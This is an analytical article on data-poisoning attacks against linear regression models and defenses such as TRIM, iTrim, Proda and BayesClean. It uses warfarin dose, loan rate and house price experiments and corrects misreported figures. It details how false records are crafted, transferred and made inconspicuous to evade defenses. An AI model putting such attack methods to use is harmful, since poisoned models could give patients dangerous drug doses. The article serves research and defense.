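TRIM, the defense that Nita-Rotaru and her co-authors propose, starts by fitting the model to $n$ records picked at random from all $n+p$. It then keeps the $n$ records with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats until the loss stops falling. Some false records may survive, but only if they lie close enough to the line to do little harm. The ideal result would be the global optimum, the model and set of $n$ records that together have the lowest possible loss. For that optimum $\hat\theta$, the authors prove that some set $D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ clean records satisfies

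$$\mathrm{MSE}(D', \hat\theta) \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, L(D_{tr}, \theta_0)$$

where $\alpha = p/n$ and $\theta_0$ is the model fitted to clean data alone. At $\alpha = 20\%$ the factor is 1.25. The theorem makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the false records, but TRIM may stop at a local optimum, which the theorem does not cover.

The ten houses show how large this gap can be. With two false records at $(1, 0)$, TRIM recovers the true line from any starting set. With three (a poisoning rate of 23%), the starting set may leave out three of the five honest houses at $x=1$. The first fit then predicts 0.28 there, closer to the false price of 0 than to the true price of 0.7, so TRIM keeps the false records, discards three honest ones and stops. The clean MSE is 0.088, compared with 0.034 without a defense and zero at the global optimum.

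The bound also doesn't cover the clean records outside $D'$, which make up a fifth of all clean records at $\alpha = 20\%$. The authors argue that the error on $D'$ should be close to the error on all the clean data, as it would be if $D'$ were a random sample. But $D'$ consists of clean records that were kept because the optimal model fits them well enough. The clean records left out could all be of one kind, such as those of patients who need unusually high doses.

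In the experiments, TRIM looked much better than the bound guarantees. Its MSE was within 1% of the clean model's for both ridge and LASSO, except for a LASSO model of house prices, where it was 6.42% lower. TRIM was also the fastest defense, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data. The authors conclude that these results hold for all their attacks, but the defense experiments they describe use only OptP.

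The code has a more serious problem. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that the released program appended the false records after the honest ones and that TRIM's first fit used the first $n$ rows instead of a random selection, so TRIM started from the clean data. When they shuffled the rows, TRIM still cut the average MSE on house prices compared with no defense, by 38% against the rounded starting rule and 70% against the unrounded one. But their own best defense cut it by 87% against the rounded rule, so TRIM was still far from the clean model. In a simulation of radio transmissions, TRIM's MSE was 32% and 7% higher than with no defense. The "within 1%" result is probably not evidence of how TRIM performs from a random start.

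### How many records to discard

The main objection to TRIM is that the defender has to supply $p$, the number of false records. Müller and colleagues poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0 to 10%. False records stayed in when the assumed rate was too low, and when it was too high, TRIM threw out honest records and the error on new cases rose again. The defender cannot use an ordinary validation set to find the right rate, because it may contain false records too.

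Their answer, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of assumed rates and tracks the loss on the records that remain. The loss falls steeply as long as TRIM is removing false records, then levels off. iTrim picks the first rate at which the loss differs by less than 0.001 from the loss at the previous rate. Müller and colleagues tested both methods against the Flip attack on 26 datasets, with the rows shuffled. They gave TRIM an assumed rate of 14% and let iTrim search up to 14%. iTrim did better, especially when the true rate was far below 14%, and took 1.6 minutes per dataset on average.

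In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Oprea and colleagues assume their worst case of 20% when the poisoning rate is unknown. Their defense, Proda, fits lines to many small random groups of records, enough that at least one group almost certainly contains only honest records. It refits each line to the $n$ records nearest to it and keeps the set with the lowest MSE. They argue that overestimating the rate mainly increases Proda's computing time, since the records it keeps should still represent the honest data. They also note that TRIM could take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, though Jagielski and colleagues never saw it need more than a few dozen.

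All three methods depend on false records having larger errors than honest ones. iTrim also needs a clear gap between the two groups, because without one the loss has no sharp bend to find. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reported that poisoning designed to be less conspicuous gets past existing defenses, including TRIM, and that using a defense can then be worse than using none.

They propose a defense called BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of uncertainty around each prediction, and rejects records that fall too far outside that range. The defender does not have to specify how many records to reject. The cutoff is the same multiple of the prediction's standard deviation for every dataset and poisoning rate. The range widens as the share of false records grows, because they make the model's predictions less certain. In their tests, BayesClean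 was competitive with the other defenses against conspicuous attacks at low poisoning rates. Its advantage appeared mostly at poisoning rates above 20–30%, which are higher than those the 2018 paper considers.

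## What the attacks did to drug doses, loan rates and house prices

Poisoning rates of 20% and below were enough to ruin undefended models on two of the three public datasets that Jagielski and colleagues tested:

- **Warfarin doses.** The records cover 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The response variable is the dose, and the 67 features include demographic details, other medicines and variants of two genes. Turning categories into yes-or-no columns brings the number of features to 167.
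- **Loan interest rates.** These are 887,383 loans from Lending Club, a platform on which people lend to one another. The 75 features become 89.
- **House prices.** There are 1,460 houses, and the 81 features become 275.

The researchers took 1,400 records from each dataset and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. A poisoning rate of 20% means adding about 117 false records to the roughly 467 honest ones in the training set. The researchers tested rates from 4% to 20% and averaged the results over five runs.

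The training sets are small for models with up to 276 weights. On the full Lending Club data, an attacker would need to add about 222,000 false loans to poison 20% of the training data. A lender also could not use the loan model to set rates, because its features include how much of the loan the borrower has already paid off.

### House prices and loan rates

The table gives the MSE of LASSO models at a 20% poisoning rate for the gradient attack variants the authors report. BGD is in the first row.

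| Starting response | What moves | Error measured on | House prices | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | $x$ | Training data | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Rounded | $x$ | Training data | 0.172 | 0.033 |
| Unrounded | $x$ and $y$ | Training data | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| Rounded | $x$ and $y$ | Training data | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| Unrounded | $x$ and $y$ | Validation data | 0.369 | not reported |
| Rounded | $x$ and $y$ | Validation data | not reported | 0.0376 |

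On house prices, the best variant did 6.83 times as much damage as BGD. (In one passage the authors credit this result to the rounded start, but their tables list the unrounded one.) The poisoned model's MSE of 0.369 corresponds to a typical error of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is worse than guessing 0.5 for every house, which would never be off by more than 0.5 and so would have an MSE of at most 0.25.

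It was also worse than a model that uses no features and is fitted to the same poisoned data. That model predicts the average response, which false records can shift by at most 0.2 at this poisoning rate, so its MSE on clean data would be about 0.26 in the worst case. LASSO turns into this model when the penalty $\lambda$ is large enough, so a learner who retuned $\lambda$ on trusted houses could have avoided at least 30% of the error. The actual reduction would probably be much larger, because the worst case requires about half the houses to have the lowest possible price and the rest the highest.

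The best variant reached an MSE of 0.369 with a poisoning rate of only 12%, or about 64 false houses, and did no better at 16% or 20%. That was almost 11 times BGD's MSE of 0.034 at 12%, a larger ratio than the 6.83 that the authors call their best case. They also report that OptP raised the MSE to as much as 155.7 times the clean model's, but they don't name the model. If it was this one, the clean MSE was about 0.0024, and BGD had also multiplied that by 23.

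Jagielski and colleagues emphasize the benefit of moving the false response $y$ along with the features $x$, but these results don't isolate that benefit. When the attacker measured error on the training data, letting $y$ move changed the MSE by between −4% and +7%. On house prices, rounding the starting response tripled the damage, and measuring error on validation data instead of training data multiplied it by seven. The variant that reached 0.369 may well have needed to move $y$, because an unrounded response can't otherwise reach the edge of the range. Checking this would take a run with error measured on validation data and only $x$ moving, which Jagielski and colleagues do not report for house prices.

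On loans, the best variant's MSE was only 39% higher than BGD's. The authors explain that a straight line fits the loan data poorly even without poisoning. The MSE is already high and the clean records are scattered, so a poisoned record can't be much further from the line than they are. When the clean records lie close to the line, as the house prices do, a poisoned record can shift the line more.

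The number of features may also matter. With 275 features in the house data, an attacker can combine values so that the clean model predicts a price far above 1. A false response of 0 at that point is further from the regression line than any genuine house could be. The loan data have the fewest features of the three datasets and the house data the most, so the experiments can't distinguish this explanation from the authors'.

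### The fast attack against the slow one

OptP generally did more damage than StatP, but it had no clear advantage in three of the six pairings of ridge or LASSO with a dataset. On loans, StatP did 11% more damage than OptP to LASSO and about the same damage to ridge. The two attacks also did about the same damage to ridge on warfarin doses.

The authors also tried the attacks on the PDF files that Xiao and colleagues had classified. OptP and BGD performed almost identically there, as expected for a classification task. StatP beat both by 40% against ridge. The authors suspect that pushing every feature to the edge of its allowed range works especially well against ridge. Anyone who knows enough to run OptP could also run StatP, so these results are further evidence that OptP often misses the most damaging records.

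It is unclear whether BGD or StatP is more effective. In the text, the authors rank BGD above StatP in general, but in the graph captions they describe StatP as more effective.

StatP is far faster than OptP, though its bigger advantage is that it needs little information. On house prices, OptP took 337 seconds against ridge and 408 against LASSO, while StatP took about a tenth of a second. On loans, OptP took 160 seconds against LASSO and StatP about a hundredth of a second. The difference in speed probably matters little to an attacker who poisons a dataset once, since even running all eight variants of the gradient attack on the house data would take about an hour on the authors' machines (they used four, with 32 cores each).

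### Attacks designed on other data

Jagielski and colleagues also tested how well false records designed on substitute data work on the real model. The table shows the MSE from these transferred attacks divided by the MSE from attacks designed on the real training data, so a value above 1 means the transferred attack did more damage.

| Data | OptP, LASSO | OptP, ridge | StatP, LASSO | StatP, ridge |
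|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin doses | 1.092 | 1.301 | 0.971 | 0.927 |
| Loans | 1.028 | 1.100 | 1.110 | 0.989 |
| House prices | 1.779 | 0.479 | 1.034 | 0.886 |

Losing access to the training data cost the attacker very little in most cases. StatP's results stayed within about 11% of the originals, which makes sense for an attack that uses only summary statistics. OptP did better with substitute data in five cases out of six. (The authors write that transferred OptP attacks had a 3% lower MSE on LASSO, but all three LASSO ratios are above 1, so they probably misread the 1.028.)

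The exceptions are both on house prices, where OptP did 78% more damage to LASSO and less than half as much to ridge. The authors leave these to future work. One possible reason is that the models fit 276 weights to only 467 houses, so two samples of houses can produce quite different models. OptP had raised the ridge model's MSE about sixtyfold, so 0.479 of that would still be a 29-fold increase.

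Four of the six authors, including Nita-Rotaru, later studied why attacks transfer. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2019), Demontis, Melis and colleagues tested poisoning on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s or recognize a face. One was a ridge classifier, which is ridge regression fitted to class labels.

Their analysis starts with a small change to a false record. The attacker chooses the change that most increases the error of the stand-in model, whose gradient is $\nabla \hat L$. The real model has a different gradient, $\nabla L$. To a first approximation, the transferred change achieves this fraction of what an equally large change designed on the real model would achieve:

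$$R = \frac{\nabla \hat L \cdot \nabla L}{\lVert\nabla \hat L\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert}$$

$R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At right angles, the transferred change has no effect. In the digit experiments, $R$ correlated with how much damage transferred attacks did relative to direct ones.

For poisoning, the gradients usually aligned best when the stand-in model was regularized about as strongly as the real one. Demontis and colleagues therefore advise an attacker to find out how strongly the target is regularized. Attacks built on strongly regularized ridge and logistic stand-ins were exceptions, and transferred better to linear classifiers in general. The team also found that weakly regularized models were easier to poison than strongly regularized models of the same type.

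This helps explain why the attacks transferred well in 2018. The attacker in those experiments knew the learning algorithm and had similar data, so the stand-in model was probably regularized about as strongly as the target. An attacker who had to guess the algorithm might do worse.

The formula can't explain ratios above 1, because a cosine never exceeds 1. Demontis and colleagues saw such ratios too. They suggest that a smoother stand-in model can lead the gradient procedure past a poor local peak to a better one, an effect that an approximation based on small changes doesn't capture. The same may have happened to OptP on substitute data, though nobody has tested this for the regression attacks.

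### Warfarin doses

The authors translated only the warfarin results into real-world terms. Doctors check warfarin treatment with a blood test called the INR, which measures how long the blood takes to clot and should usually come out between 2 and 3. The dataset includes only patients in this range, so each recorded dose is one that worked. The authors compared each patient's original dose with the dose predicted after an OptP attack at a poisoning rate of 20%:

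| Share of patients | Change in dose, ridge | Change in dose, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | at least 31.54% | at least 37.20% |
| 75% | at least 87.50% | at least 93.49% |
| 50% | at least 150.99% | at least 139.31% |
| 25% | at least 274.18% | at least 224.08% |
| 10% | at least 459.63% | at least 358.89% |

These figures are quantiles, and Jagielski and colleagues misdescribe them. They write in their introduction that the doses of 75% of patients changed by "an average of 93.49%", but 93.49% is the smallest change in that group. Based on the other LASSO quantiles, the group's average must be at least 170%, so the wording understates the damage. Jagielski and colleagues also call 359% a maximum, although a tenth of patients had changes at least that large and the change for ridge regression was 459.63% at the same quantile.

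A dose can't fall by more than 100% without becoming negative, so for at least half the patients, the poisoned LASSO model either multiplied the dose by at least 2.4 or predicted a negative dose, which any doctor would reject. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the median change was still 75.06%.

The misreading has spread to policy writing. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, repeats the "average of 93.49%" and lists the experiment among "Prominent Real-World Data Poisoning Case Studies", though he describes it in the entry as a controlled research study. No patient received a dose from a poisoned model. Hershkovitz also cites the experiment as evidence of what "small, targeted changes" to medical data can do, but the attack supplied a fifth of the training data and aimed to harm predictions for everyone.

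*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* includes a second warfarin experiment, with a smaller and more plausible attack. Müller and colleagues observe that 59 contributors assembled the dataset, so each supplied 1.7% of it on average. They used their Flip attack to add 2% false records, about what one average contributor could supply, and trained seven types of model on the poisoned data.

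The median error, measured as the average absolute gap between predicted and correct doses rather than as MSE, rose from 8.49 to 11.07. About 21% fewer patients would have received an acceptable dose (one within 20% of the correct dose). For both LASSO and ridge, the number of acceptable doses fell by about 22%. Huber regression was almost unaffected, and its error rose from 8.40 to 8.46.

If these errors are in milligrams a week, as the doses in the 2018 paper are, the typical error rose from about 28% of the median dose to 37%. That is a much smaller effect than in the 2018 experiment, but the attack needs only a tenth of the poisoning rate and no access to the model. It is also harder to notice, because a 30% increase in error might make the model look mediocre rather than broken, as tripled doses would. The data came from research centers, not members of the public, so the attacker would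 still need to be one of those centers or have someone inside one.

### Would blood tests catch a bad dose?

A predicted warfarin dose is only a starting dose. *Guidance for the practical management of warfarin therapy*, a clinical guideline for patients with clots in their veins, recommends starting most patients on 5 or 10 mg a day and never on more than 10 mg. From the third day, doctors should measure the INR daily and adjust the dose. Taro's *Warfarin Sodium Tablets Prescribing Information* (2022) also recommends daily tests until the INR is stable.

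The 10 mg daily ceiling would stop the most extreme predictions. With the median LASSO change, an increase of 139%, a patient who needs the median dose of 30 mg a week would be given 72 mg, or slightly more than 10 mg a day. But a patient who needs only 15.5 mg a week would be given 37 mg, or 5.3 mg a day, which looks like an ordinary starting dose. This patient would be at risk, though hardly more so than on the guideline's standard 5 mg, so for patients like this, poisoning mainly takes away the benefit of having a model.

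Daily tests should expose such an overdose within days, so most of the danger comes before the first results. Bleeding is more likely in this starting period and at higher doses, according to the official warning reproduced in NDCList's *Warfarin Sodium*.

Less frequent testing would leave a wrong dose in place for longer. According to the guideline, distance and physical limitations make daily tests difficult for some patients. A guideline for people with artificial heart valves, *Follow-up and management of valvular heart disease patients with prosthetic valve*, recommends a test every two to four days at first. In a pilot study of dosing software, *Application of a warfarin dosing calculator to guide individualized dosing*, patients initially had weekly tests after leaving the hospital. The software also helped decide whether to change the dose when a test result was too high or too low.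 Poisoned software like this could give bad advice about the correction as well as the first dose, although the doctor would still see the test result.

Blood tests would therefore probably cut most of these overdoses short, but neither warfarin experiment models what happens after the first dose. The potential harm is also shrinking as doctors move patients from warfarin to newer drugs. According to *The evolving landscape of pharmacogenomics*, this shift makes choosing doses by genotype less important, although doing so makes the first dose more accurate and reduces early overtreatment.
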